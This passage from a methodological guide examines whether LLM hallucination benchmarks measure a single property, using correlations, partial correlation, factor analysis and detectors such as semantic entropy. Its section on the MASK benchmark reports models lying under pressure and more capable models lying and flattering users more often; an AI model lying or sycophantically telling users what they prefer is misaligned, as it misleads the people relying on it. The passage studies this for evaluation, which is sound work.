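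But the .526 is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the paper's lists, the comparison covers eight reasoning, two comprehension and ten refusal benchmarks. AI models graded nine of the ten refusal benchmarks and none of the others, so the AI-graded tests are almost the same set as the refusal tests. Of the 190 pairs the 20 benchmarks form, only 35 match on concept but not format, or on format but not concept. One benchmark, a multiple-choice refusal test called SGBench-mcq, appears in 19 of the 35. The other 16 pair reasoning with comprehension, which might correlate because strong models are good at both. The first coding gives a fairer comparison, since reasoning tests come in both multiple-choice and exact-answer forms, and it still gives format twice the weight of concept.

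The results on social bias are more convincing because a single benchmark covers several groups. If gender bias and racial bias were separate properties that the tests measured well, two tests of gender bias should agree better than one benchmark's gender and race scores. Desai and colleagues found the reverse. The average correlation was .72 higher between scores for different groups on the same benchmark than between scores for the same group on different benchmarks. Racism and sexism may go together in models, which would explain the high agreement within a benchmark but not the poor agreement between two tests of gender bias.

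None of this is direct evidence about hallucination, because the study has no hallucination category. It classes TruthfulQA as a knowledge benchmark, whereas *CHORD* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, calls it "a direct benchmark for factual hallucination". The question-level analysis includes only four knowledge benchmarks, which are TruthfulQA (myths), MMLU (general exams), MedQA (medical exams) and OpenbookQA (school science). TruthfulQA is in three of the six pairs behind the .002 in the table. On average, a single ability predicted answers about myths and answers to exam questions about as well as separate abilities did. However, all four tests are multiple choice, so shared format could explain some of that result.

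A hallucination study could separate the effect of format from the type of failure by asking about both myths and obscure facts in both multiple-choice and free-answer form. If scores on the two multiple-choice tests agree more closely than scores on the two myth tests, format explains more of the agreement than the type of failure does. Some failures, such as invented citations, can only sensibly be tested with free answers. For these, researchers could at least remove the effect of a shared grader by regrading every answer with a grader from another company, using a different grader for each benchmark.

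### One ability behind many scores

Desai and colleagues did not remove general ability from their comparisons, though they say it may drive performance on many benchmarks, whatever concept they test. Kearns cites two studies that found average correlations of .56 and .73 between pairs of benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed scores for 156 models on ten common benchmarks and found that one dimension accounted for 75% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) put the figure at 90% across five benchmarks.

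With ability affecting so many scores, the obvious check is to see how closely a supposed hallucination score follows it. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, did this for a wide range of safety benchmarks, in four steps:

1. Collect each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, such as school mathematics and medical exams, and rescale each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
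2. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of the 12 scores that varies most across models.
3. Use each model's value on that combination as its capabilities score.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the capabilities scores and each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer behaviour.

Across 26 chat models, the component captured 70.8% of the variation in scores on the 12 benchmarks. The capabilities score ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for the much larger Mixtral 8x22B.

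Ren and colleagues found a correlation of .812 between TruthfulQA and this score. That was higher than the .777 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that clearly tests capability. Even among base models, TruthfulQA's correlation was .697. So for the models of 2024, a high TruthfulQA score was mostly another sign of a strong model. Assuming that two things differ because they have different names is a mistake that Ren and colleagues call the jangle fallacy.

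Their test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat back whatever answer the user prefers, went the other way. Its correlation with the capabilities score was −66.8%, meaning that stronger models gave in to the user more. This matters for anyone who finds a negative correlation between two kinds of false answer. If ability were the only thing connecting TruthfulQA and the sycophancy test, their scores should correlate at about

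.812 × (−.668) ≈ −.54

General ability can produce disagreement between benchmarks as easily as agreement. For example, it could create an apparent trade-off between resisting myths and resisting flattery without either one causing the other.

### Two measures of calibration

How closely a score follows ability can depend on the formula used to calculate it as well as on the questions. Ren and colleagues showed this with calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model's stated confidence is 70%, its answers should be right 70% of the time. Calibration matters for hallucination because a model can't decline only the questions it would get wrong unless it can predict, at least roughly, which ones those are.

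On MMLU, two standard measures differed in how closely they tracked accuracy across chat models. Performance on the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on the same questions. The correlation was 20.1% for the root-mean-square calibration error, which compares each level of confidence with the model's actual accuracy at that level.

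Some algebra explains the difference. Write *c* for the model's confidence and *p*(*c*) for the share of answers that are right at that confidence. In the simple case of one confidence per answer, averaging over all answers gives

Brier score = average of (*p*(*c*) − *c*)² + average of *p*(*c*)(1 − *p*(*c*))

The first term is the squared calibration error. The second has nothing to do with whether the confidence was justified, and it shrinks as a model gets more of its answers right. Two imaginary models, each with the same confidence in every answer, show the effect:

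| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | First term | Second term | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0 | .25 | .25 |
| B | 80% | 95% | .0225 | .0475 | .07 |

Model A's confidence exactly matches its accuracy, while model B's confidence is 15 points below its accuracy. B still gets a far better Brier score because it answers more questions correctly.

Hallucination scores that count wrong answers as a share of all questions have the same weakness, because a knowledgeable model can do well on them without being cautious.

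*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in R-Judge, in which models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, correlated with MMLU at .71. Specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly labels safe, correlated with MMLU at only .16. But the correlation between specificity and MMLU had been .85 for the first nine models tested, so a researcher who stopped there would have concluded that specificity also measured capability.

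### What newer models show

The models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier. The best later evidence about TruthfulQA comes from *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. TruthfulQA grouped with Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests, in what the researchers called a truthfulness factor. That factor was almost unrelated to how strictly models refuse requests (a correlation of .01), which rules out strict refusal as the explanation for a good TruthfulQA score. But the study included no capability benchmarks, so the factor could still reflect general ability.

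Newer evidence suggests that general ability doesn't explain how often models guess. Jackson and colleagues compared AA-Omniscience with their firm's Intelligence Index in late 2025, before the index included any AA-Omniscience scores. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but badly on AA-Omniscience because they guessed so often. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model with weaker general scores, did better on AA-Omniscience than several more capable models. Jackson and colleagues concluded that overall intelligence doesn't reliably predict a low hallucination rate.

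They gave no correlation coefficient, however, and a few striking exceptions could occur even with a moderate correlation. The leading models of autumn 2026 are stronger evidence, since they are all very capable but have very different hallucination rates. Differences in general ability are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Training that rewards or discourages abstention is a more likely cause.

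These results make general ability a strong explanation for agreement between benchmarks that mostly reward correct answers, but a weaker one for agreement in how readily models guess.

### Holding general ability constant

Partial correlation estimates how much two scores would still agree among models of equal ability. If *x* and *y* are the two hallucination benchmarks and *z* is general ability, then

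*r*(*xy*, holding *z* constant) = (*r*(*xy*) − *r*(*xz*) × *r*(*yz*)) / √((1 − *r*(*xz*)²)(1 − *r*(*yz*)²))

Suppose the two benchmarks correlate at .60 and have correlations of .8 and .7 with general ability. Ability alone would produce a correlation of .8 × .7 = .56, which leaves .04. Dividing by the variation that ability doesn't explain gives

.04 / √((1 − .64)(1 − .49)) = .04 / √(.36 × .51) ≈ .09

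General ability accounted for almost all of the .60 correlation between the benchmarks, so that correlation is not good evidence for a single hallucination property. If the benchmarks had correlated at .70, about .33 would have remained after controlling for general ability, which would be worth investigating.

A similar procedure uses rankings instead of raw scores. Wang and colleagues ranked the models on each benchmark and on a capability measure that averaged MMLU and GPQA. They used each model's capability rank to predict its rank on two benchmarks, then correlated the prediction errors. After this adjustment, one clear correlation remained, at .72, between AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, and a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so they should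 still correlate after the adjustment if they measure the same property (convergent validity). The interval was wide, from .17 to .97, because the analysis included only 19 models.

Small samples are a bigger problem when little correlation remains after accounting for ability. With 30 models, the 95% interval around the remaining correlation of .09 in the worked example runs from about −.28 to .44. It would take around 900 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. A study of 30 models can show that ability explains much of the agreement between two benchmarks, but it can't rule out other causes.

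The adjustment also fails if the ability score is noisy, because it then removes only part of the effect of ability. For example, two benchmarks that share only ability, and have true correlations of .8 and .7 with it, will correlate with each other at .56. If the researcher's ability score has a reliability of .8, the measured correlations with ability fall to about .72 and .63, and the partial correlation between the benchmarks is .21 instead of zero. A researcher could easily mistake that remainder for a hallucination property. Averaging many capability benchmarks reduces the problem by making the ability score more reliable.

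### Lying as an outside comparison

Discriminant validity also requires comparing hallucination with a property that should be distinct from it. Lying is a good choice because it also produces false statements. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by comparing a model's answers under pressure to mislead with its answers without that pressure.

Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). A "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where a false statement would help, such as writing a press statement. Neutral questions then establish the model's belief, *B*. The researchers ask three times, add two related questions if the fact is a yes-or-no matter, and record "no belief" if the answers conflict. With *S* for the statement under pressure and *T* for the truth,

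- the model is inaccurate if *B* ≠ *T*
- the model lies if *S* ≠ *B*

Inaccuracy here is close to what this reference calls falsehood and ignorance. Lying is different in principle, because the model gives the right answer, or at least a consistent one, when it isn't under pressure. An AI judge sorts the responses, and its final verdicts agreed with human labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be right more often (a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy) but also to lie more often (−59.9% with honesty). A benchmark that counts only wrong beliefs therefore can't replace one that measures lying, even though both involve false statements.

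The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model that evades the question or has no consistent belief counts as not lying. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in 13.1% of examples, the lowest rate of the 32 models in the paper's full results, but it was openly honest in only 13.9%. The negative correlation weakened when the researchers dropped the cases without a belief, and it disappeared when they also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a lie in any run.

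The full results show the same pattern. Across all 32 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and the rate of lying is .55. Among the 21 models with accuracy above 60%, it is −.21, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. Most of the apparent link between accuracy and lying comes from small models that rarely give a definite answer.

These figures also provide a real example of the partial correlation, with training compute as a proxy for general ability. If compute alone explained the relationship between accuracy and honesty, their correlation would be .873 × (−.599) ≈ −.52, close to the observed −.55. With compute held constant, the correlation shrinks to about −.07. This is approximate because the correlations with compute cover 27 models and the one between accuracy and honesty covers 32, but it suggests that accuracy and honesty are almost unrelated once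 compute is accounted for.

MASK would be a useful addition to any set of hallucination benchmarks. One of its six types of prompt tests whether a model invents or manipulates statistics under pressure, which would look like fabrication to a reader who saw only the output. If scores on a benchmark of invented citations correlated as strongly with MASK honesty scores as with other hallucination benchmarks, the citation benchmark might be measuring a willingness to say whatever the task seems to call for. That would need a different remedy from a gap in the model's knowledge.

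### Does the adjustment remove too much?

A reasonable objection to holding general ability constant is that ability may be one of the causes of hallucination. Knowledge prevents errors, since a model that has learned a researcher's birthday can give the real date instead of making one up. A doctor who compared signs of frailty only among people of the same age would similarly exclude much of what makes people frail. On this view, the partial correlation is only .09 because controlling for ability also removed part of what the researcher meant to study.

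The objection is right that the adjusted figure can't measure how much hallucination matters or what causes it. Users who want to know which model will mislead them least need the unadjusted score, whatever produces it. It also follows from the objection that an adjusted correlation near zero doesn't mean hallucination is unreal.

Adjusting for general ability tests only whether hallucination deserves its own name and score. If ability fully determined how often models hallucinate, a capability score would already provide the same information, and no set of correlations could tell the two apart. Frailty is worth measuring separately from age because some 80-year-olds are much frailer than others, and doctors can measure the difference. Hallucination would merit a separate score if models of equal ability differed consistently, so that those that guessed less about obscure facts also invented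 fewer citations and repeated fewer myths.

The AA-Omniscience results show that equally capable models differ in how readily they guess. They don't show that models that guess more readily are also more prone to other failures, and there is some reason to doubt that they repeat more myths. A model that has learned a misconception as fact may state it with high confidence, so training the model to abstain when unsure might not stop it from repeating the misconception.

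The result also depends on which tests make up the ability score. A score built from knowledge tests removes nearly all of the effect of knowing more, while one built from mathematics and coding removes less of it. It would make sense to run the adjustment with each score. If two hallucination benchmarks still agree after controlling for mathematics and coding but not after controlling for knowledge, what they share is probably knowledge. This comparison only works if the two kinds of ability can vary separately. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of .04 between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge, which is slightly encouraging, but some of its correlations rest on as few as five models. In the larger study of 156 models, all ten benchmarks followed the general dimension closely, so the two adjustments might give much the same result.

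## Fitting factor models to the failures

A correlation table compares benchmarks two at a time. Factor analysis tests whether a few hidden properties, called factors, could have produced all the correlations together. It uses the formula from earlier, *y*ᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ, in which statisticians call λᵢ the "loading" of measure *i* on the factor η. If every score has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors are unrelated, two measures of one factor correlate at the product of their loadings:

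*r*ᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ

Four measures have six correlations but only four loadings, so the data can prove the formula wrong.

Three alternative factor models could explain the four failures. In the table, φ (phi) is the correlation between two failures' factors, *g* is a loading on a general factor, and *s* is a loading on a factor specific to one failure.

| Factor model | What it assumes | Correlation within a failure | Correlation between failures |
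|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | One property drives all four failures | λᵢλⱼ | λᵢλⱼ |
| Correlated factors | Each failure has its own property, and these may be related | λᵢλⱼ | λᵢλⱼφ |
| General plus specific | One property drives all four, and each failure also has its own | *g*ᵢ*g*ⱼ + *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ | *g*ᵢ*g*ⱼ |

Researchers can fit factor models in two ways. In an exploratory analysis, software estimates every loading and the researcher interprets the factors afterwards. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which measures belong to which factor, sets the other loadings to zero, and checks whether the resulting model can reproduce the correlations. Only a confirmatory analysis tests a theory stated in advance. For example, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a factor model with one factor per trait poorly fitted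 every language model's answers to a standard questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits.

### A one-factor table by hand

Suppose there is one measure of each failure, and the loadings on a single factor are .8 for falsehood, .7 for misconception, .6 for ignorance and .5 for fabrication. Multiplying the loadings gives these correlations:

| | Falsehood | Misconception | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
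| Misconception | .56 | | |
| Ignorance | .48 | .42 | |
| Fabrication | .40 | .35 | .30 |

There are three ways to split the four failures into two pairs. Each split gives two correlations, and their product contains all four loadings once, so the three products must be equal:

- falsehood–misconception × ignorance–fabrication: .56 × .30 = .168
- falsehood–ignorance × misconception–fabrication: .48 × .35 = .168
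- falsehood–fabrication × misconception–ignorance: .40 × .42 = .168

Now raise the correlation between ignorance and fabrication from .30 to .60. The first product doubles to .336 while the others stay at .168. The contradiction also appears if someone tries to work backwards to the loading for falsehood, which any two of the other failures can supply:

- from misconception and ignorance: √(.56 × .48 / .42) = .80
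- from misconception and fabrication: √(.56 × .40 / .35) = .80
- from ignorance and fabrication: √(.48 × .40 / .60) ≈ .57

A measure can't have two different loadings on the same factor, so the one-factor model fails even though the average correlation rose from .42 to .47. High correlations between benchmarks are not enough to establish a single property, because they also have to follow the right pattern.

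The altered table does fit two correlated factors, one for falsehood and misconception and one for ignorance and fabrication. The correlation between the factors comes from the ratio of the products:

φ = √(.168 / .336) ≈ .71

But it fits a general-plus-specific model equally well. The four original loadings can stay the same if ignorance and fabrication also share a specific factor that adds .30 to their correlation. An AI grader used for only those two tests could add the same .30. Four measures can be enough to reject a single-factor model, but choosing a model to replace it requires several measures of each failure, in different formats.

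Real correlations also contain sampling error, so the three products are never exactly equal. With 30 language models, the 95% interval around an observed correlation of .30 reaches .60, so the change that made the one-factor model fail could happen by chance.

Software therefore looks for the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations and summarises the remaining mismatch. Two common summaries are the comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is best, and the root-mean-square error of approximation (RMSEA), where 0 is best. According to Kearns, social scientists generally accept a CFI of at least .90 and an RMSEA of at most .10.

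### Two language models behind a factor

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) published *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, which they believed was the first study of this kind. They ran an exploratory factor analysis on the scores of 29 language models on 27 HELM tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Together these accounted for 82% of the variation in scores. The fit was poor (CFI = .70, RMSEA = .26), as the researchers expected from so small a sample.

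TruthfulQA loaded on the reasoning factor, at 1.03, while WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, loaded mainly on comprehension, at .82. TruthfulQA correlated at .92 with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but at only .50 with WikiFact. Resisting myths, which TruthfulQA tests, therefore seemed to have more in common with arithmetic than with knowing facts. Burnell and colleagues suggested that a language model has to reason its way to the right answers on TruthfulQA rather than rely on stored knowledge, which may be misleading.

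The "reasoning" factor largely separates two closely related models from the rest. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, and the next-best language model scored 1.04. These two account for about 78% of the spread in the 29 published scores, measured by the sum of their squares. If OpenAI's training on human preferences improved both truthfulness and mathematics, the two abilities would fall under the same factor even if they had no mechanism in common.

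Burnell and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, and TruthfulQA still loaded on the reasoning factor, at 1.00. This gives some reassurance about the calculation, but the second analysis used the same 29 language models, so the same two models could dominate it.

### Where TruthfulQA falls in a larger sample

*METABENCH* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) used far more data, from a public leaderboard, to find which benchmark questions were redundant. The data were answers from more than 5,000 language models to 28,632 questions in six benchmarks. One of the six was TruthfulQA, and the others covered science, mathematics, general exams and two kinds of commonsense puzzle.

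Kipnis and colleagues estimated one ability per benchmark and found a single common factor behind all six. The factor's rank correlation with the total score was .94. This fits the strong general dimension found in other studies, but even a dominant factor can miss something distinctive that one of the benchmarks measures.

Huang and Gu (2026), in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, reanalysed the shortened benchmark, with 858 questions and 5,055 language models. They used individual answers instead of totals. Their formula extends the one used in educational testing, so that each language model *m* has several abilities θ and each question *i* has a loading on every one:

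*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ζᵢ + λᵢ₁θₘ₁ + λᵢ₂θₘ₂ + …)))

Here ζᵢ (zeta) is how easy the question is. The TruthfulQA questions loaded most heavily on a third factor, which Huang and Gu interpreted as resistance to misconceptions.

This is the best evidence so far that imitative misconceptions form a separate factor, and the sample is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. But the questions grouped into factors by benchmark, and only TruthfulQA tested misconceptions. Its questions also share a style of wording, an answer key and a scoring rule. Bang and colleagues object that scoring by the probability a language model gives each answer is too strict. A factor that reflected only features specific to TruthfulQA would look the same as one for misconceptions. Distinguishing between them would require a second set of questions about misconceptions, written by other people and scored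 differently.

A benchmark's label is a poor guide to the factor it measures. Ai2, an American research institute, describes an analysis of individual questions in WMDP, a safety benchmark about dangerous knowledge. WMDP scores were more strongly associated with general reasoning than with safety. The association with reasoning was negative, because a language model scores well whether it refuses to provide the knowledge or fails to. The HalluLens questions about invented things have a similar weakness.

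### Adding size to the factor model

Kearns tried to account for general ability within the factor model, using scores for 4,395 language models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. None of the tasks measures hallucination, so the results are relevant only to the method.

The proposal, called the structured capabilities model, has two steps. If *n* is a language model's number of parameters, then each hidden capability *f*ₖ depends partly on size, and each score depends on the capabilities:

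*f*ₖ = *w*ₖ log *n* + *u*ₖ

*y*ᵢ = λᵢ₁*f*₁ + λᵢ₂*f*₂ + … + εᵢ

The *u*ₖ term lets two language models of the same size differ in capability. Kearns also transformed the scores, because accuracy flattens out near 100% and usually doesn't fall below the rate for random guessing. All the versions had five factors.

| Version | RMSEA | Share of the explained variation due to the largest factor |
|---|---|---|
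| Original scores, size left out | .088 | 72% |
| Transformed scores, size left out | .062 | 41% |
| Transformed scores, size included | .068 | 41% |

Kearns argued that including size showed the dominant factor in the first version to be merely a stand-in for size. The middle row doesn't support this. Transforming the scores broke up the dominant factor before Kearns added size, and adding size then changed almost nothing. Size did improve two statistics that weigh fit against complexity, so it probably belongs in the factor model. But it explains only part of general ability, since the average correlation between tasks fell only from .64 to .48 when Kearns removed the effect of size from each task separately.

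The comparison with simpler approaches was also less decisive than the thesis suggests. Kearns held out each task in turn and used the weakest 80% of language models to predict the scores of the rest. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model, 1.47 for principal components, and 3.56 for model size alone. Unlike the structured capabilities model, principal components makes no allowance for measurement error. The gain over principal components wasn't statistically significant (*p* = .637), and about 70% of it came from a single task about sequences of events.

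A hallucination study should still use the same transformation. Some language models now have error rates of a few per cent while others are above 50%, and linear factor models fit scores across such a wide range poorly. Without the transformation, a researcher could mistake the curve in the data for a large common factor.

### Ten kinds of hallucination in 79 language models

*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* has the most detailed set of hallucination scores. Its benchmark, Whiteboard, gave 79 language models from 18 companies the same 80 prompts, such as one asking for a story that stays within a list of facts. Software scored each response for seven kinds of imagination and ten kinds of hallucination, without an AI grader. The ten include unsupported details, bad citations, impossible physics and accepting nonexistent things as real, but not repeating popular myths.

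The study correlated imagination with hallucination, then adjusted for general capability. Nine of the ten hallucination types went into the comparison. With the scores in their simplest form, six of the 63 pairs passed all its statistical tests:

| Imagination skill | Hallucination | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storytelling within given facts | Unsupported detail | −.60 | −.51 |
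| Forming hypotheses | Errors about what is known or exists | −.56 | −.45 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | Impossible physics or logic | −.56 | −.39 |
| Creative coding | Conflict with given facts | −.52 | −.40 |
| Storytelling within given facts | Drifting from the topic or characters | −.52 | −.36 |
| Storytelling within given facts | Contradicting or overstating the prompt | −.51 | −.32 |

Capability explains some but not all of each of these six relationships. But the six were chosen by a strict selection, and the median correlation across the 63 pairs was only −.10. Adjusting for capability shrank the correlation between the combined imagination and hallucination scores from −.41 to −.09. Part of that drop may be artificial, because the capability measure for some language models was their average on other imagination tasks.

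A factor analysis of hallucination needs the correlations among the ten hallucination types, which the paper doesn't report. They could be calculated from existing scores, but those scores need careful handling. Five of the 16 scores used in the comparison were at their lowest value for more than half of the responses, which limits how strongly they can correlate with anything. The results also depended on which companies were in the sample, since dropping one company's language models left as few as one of the six pairs in the table.

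### When language models barely differ

The same study reports that prompts accounted for 74.5% of the variation in scores and language models for only 0.41%. Knowing which prompt produced a response says a great deal about its score, and knowing which language model wrote it says almost nothing. If *V*ₘ is the share due to language models, *V*ᵣ is the share due to neither language models nor prompts alone, and *k* is the number of prompts, the reliability of a ranking is

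reliability = *V*ₘ / (*V*ₘ + *V*ᵣ/*k*)

The published shares give a reliability of .41 / (.41 + 25.09/80) ≈ .57. That matches the reliability of the imagination score, so the 0.41% describes imagination, not hallucination. The hallucination score had a higher reliability, .765. That figure and a second published reliability imply shares of about 2.4% for language models, 39% for prompts and 59% for the rest.

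Even 2.4% is small, so a score for one kind of hallucination is noisy unless it averages many prompts. Each type of task tested only a few kinds, so the score for one kind rests on fewer than 80 prompts. If a kind had 20 prompts and its variation split in the same proportions, its score would have a reliability of about .45. Two such scores could correlate at no more than about .45 even if they measured the same property, so a researcher might mistake one property for two factors. A reliability of .90 would need about 220 prompts for each score.

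More prompts would not remove the second consequence. A factor analysis across language models explains only the differences between them. Even a single factor that explained those differences perfectly would account for only 2.4% of the variation in individual responses. It could not show that most hallucinations have a common cause, because whatever makes all language models fail on the same prompt doesn't appear in the correlations.

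The 2.4% share is specific to Whiteboard, whose prompts supply the facts a language model needs and leave little room for knowledge or caution to matter. Language models differ much more in how readily they guess at obscure facts, with rates ranging from 4% to 59% on AA-Omniscience. A study of the four failures should report this share for every measure before it reports any factors.

### Rotation

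An exploratory analysis with two or more factors has no unique solution. *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025) explains that with one factor only the scale is arbitrary, but that several factors need further restrictions. The two sets of loadings below give identical correlations:

| Failure | Version A, factor 1 | Version A, factor 2 | Version B, factor 1 | Version B, factor 2 |
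|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | .60 | .40 | .71 | .14 |
| Misconception | .60 | .40 | .71 | .14 |
| Ignorance | .60 | −.40 | .14 | .71 |
| Fabrication | .60 | −.40 | .14 | .71 |

When the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two failures is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. Falsehood and misconception correlate at .60² + .40² = .52 in version A and at .71² + .14² ≈ .52 in version B. Falsehood and ignorance correlate at .20 in both.

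Version A looks like a general tendency to hallucinate plus a smaller contrast between two groups of failures, while version B looks like two nearly separate failures. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees converts one into the other, so both fit the data equally well. Software usually selects the version in which each measure loads strongly on few factors, which favours B and can hide a general factor. Burnell and colleagues tried two kinds of rotation and got similar results, but this may be because both methods favour simple loadings. A confirmatory analysis mostly avoids the problem because the researcher decides in advance which loadings are zero.

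### A perfect fit with no common cause

Even a perfect one-factor table doesn't prove that one property causes the failures. Suppose that thousands of small, unrelated features of training affect how often a language model fails. One developer filters out a conspiracy website, another adds court records, and so on. Each failure depends on a random selection of these features, all equally important. If failure *i* depends on a share *p*ᵢ of them, then two failures overlap in a share *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ, and they correlate at about

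*r*ᵢⱼ = *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ / √(*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ) = √(*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ)

If falsehood depends on 64% of the features, misconception on 49%, ignorance on 36% and fabrication on 25%, then the correlation between falsehood and misconception is √(.64 × .49) = .56. The other five correlations also match the table worked out by hand. All three products equal .168, even though no feature drives all the failures. The English psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this objection to the theory of general intelligence in 1916, and nobody can answer it with correlations alone.

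Even a perfect CFI of 1 therefore can't show whether a factor is a common cause of the failures or only a summary of them. For this reason, Kearns makes no causal claim and suggests that future studies intervene on language models directly.

### The missing study

There appears to be no published confirmatory factor analysis of the four failures. The closest study, Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), covers 12 ability tests but no measure of hallucination. They started with 3,862 language models and cut them to 591 by removing near-duplicates, which they identified partly by comparing names. Their planned factor model had four abilities, including reasoning and subject knowledge, under one general ability.

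The plan failed because the software returned negative error variances, which are impossible. This may have been partly because the three knowledge tests were too alike, with scores that correlated at .98 or more. Ilić and Gignac then explored the data and settled on a model with a general factor, a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between pairs of tests, one of which they added because the software suggested it. This model fit well, with a CFI of .984, but the fit was not independent confirmation because they had used the same data to choose the model.

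A study of the four failures would need at least three measures of each, or 12 in all. For each failure, one measure could use short questions, another could use long answers, and a third could use three-turn conversations.

| Failure | Questions | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | Facts the language model has shown it knows, with no popular wrong answer | A wrong answer |
| Ignorance | Real facts it has never produced under many different prompts | Any attempt to answer |
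| Imitative misconception | New questions about myths, with matched questions that involve none | Asserting the myth |
| Fabrication | Requests for real papers, court cases or software packages | Naming one that doesn't exist |

Each measure should have about 220 prompts, and graders from two companies should mark every answer. The first two rows need different questions for different language models, so each model would have missing answers. Huang and Gu's method can estimate abilities when answers are missing, but its theory assumes they are missing at random. Here, which answers are missing would depend on what each model knows, so the researchers would have to adjust for question difficulty.

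A sensible target would be about 200 language models from at least 40 families. If all 200 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of .30 would run from about .17 to .42. If models in the same family were so alike that each family counted as one observation, the interval would run from about −.01 to .56. A study of this size could detect large differences between the factor models but not subtle ones.

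The 12 measures give 66 correlations. A single factor has 12 loadings to estimate, four correlated factors have 18 quantities, and a general factor with four specific ones has 24. Each version would also need factors for the three formats. A more flexible factor model nearly always fits the data it was built on at least slightly better, so the researchers should compare them on families left out of the fitting. They should also include a separate measure of general ability and write down their predictions first:

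| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| The four failures' factors all correlate above .9, and still do with ability held constant | One factor |
| The correlations are clearly below .9 and form clusters | Correlated factors |
| All 12 measures share a general factor, and each failure's measures also share something more | General plus specific factors |
| The general factor correlates above .9 with the ability score | General ability under another name |
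| The measures group by format instead of by failure | None of them, because the tests are at fault |

The .9 is a judgement, and another researcher could defend .85. The second and third results can look alike, but the product check from the worked example helps to tell them apart. It applies to the six correlations between the failures' factors just as it did to the six between single measures. If the three products are about equal, one general factor can explain how the failures are related. If ignorance and fabrication are much more strongly correlated than the other products allow, the failures form clusters.

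The calculation may also fail to converge on a solution, as it did for Ilić and Gignac and for the more complicated factor models in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. The researchers should then publish the failure and test any revised factor model on new language models. Adding links until the numbers look acceptable would make the analysis exploratory again.

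## Testing whether one detector catches every failure

Correlations and factor models compare whole AI models, so they reveal little about individual responses. Detectors can provide that information because they score each response. If all four failures leave the same trace in a response, one detector should catch them all. Otherwise, a detector that works well for one failure may be useless for another.

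The usual measure of a detector is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of .5 is no better than guessing, and anything lower means the detector tends to give wrong answers lower scores than right ones.

### The main kinds of detector

The simplest detectors rely on the model's stated confidence, either by searching its answer for phrases such as "I'm not sure" or by prompting it to rate its confidence as a percentage. A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer and measures the probability it assigns to the word "True". Other detectors sample several answers to the same question and measure how consistent they are. Source checkers compare each claim with a document, usually using a second AI model. Probes are simple classifiers trained to separate right answers from wrong ones using the model's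 internal activations.

Each design implies what the detector should catch, before anyone tests it:

| Detector | Should catch | Should miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ignorance, when the model admits it | Anything the model asserts firmly |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Guessed dates and invented titles that change each time | Myths, and inventions that stay the same |
| Source check | Unfaithfulness, and falsehoods the source contradicts | Falsehoods the source repeats |
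| Probe | The kinds of error it trained on | Kinds that look different inside the model |

### Semantic entropy

The best-known detector based on repeated answers comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). It has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question about ten times, allowing some randomness.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model judges.
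3. Calculate how widely the answers spread across the groups.

In the simplest version, *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, and

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

Grouping answers by meaning keeps "Paris" and "It's Paris" from counting as a disagreement. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which form three groups of one-third each and have an entropy of about 1.10 (using natural logarithms). If a model says all three times that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, its answers form one group and have an entropy of zero.

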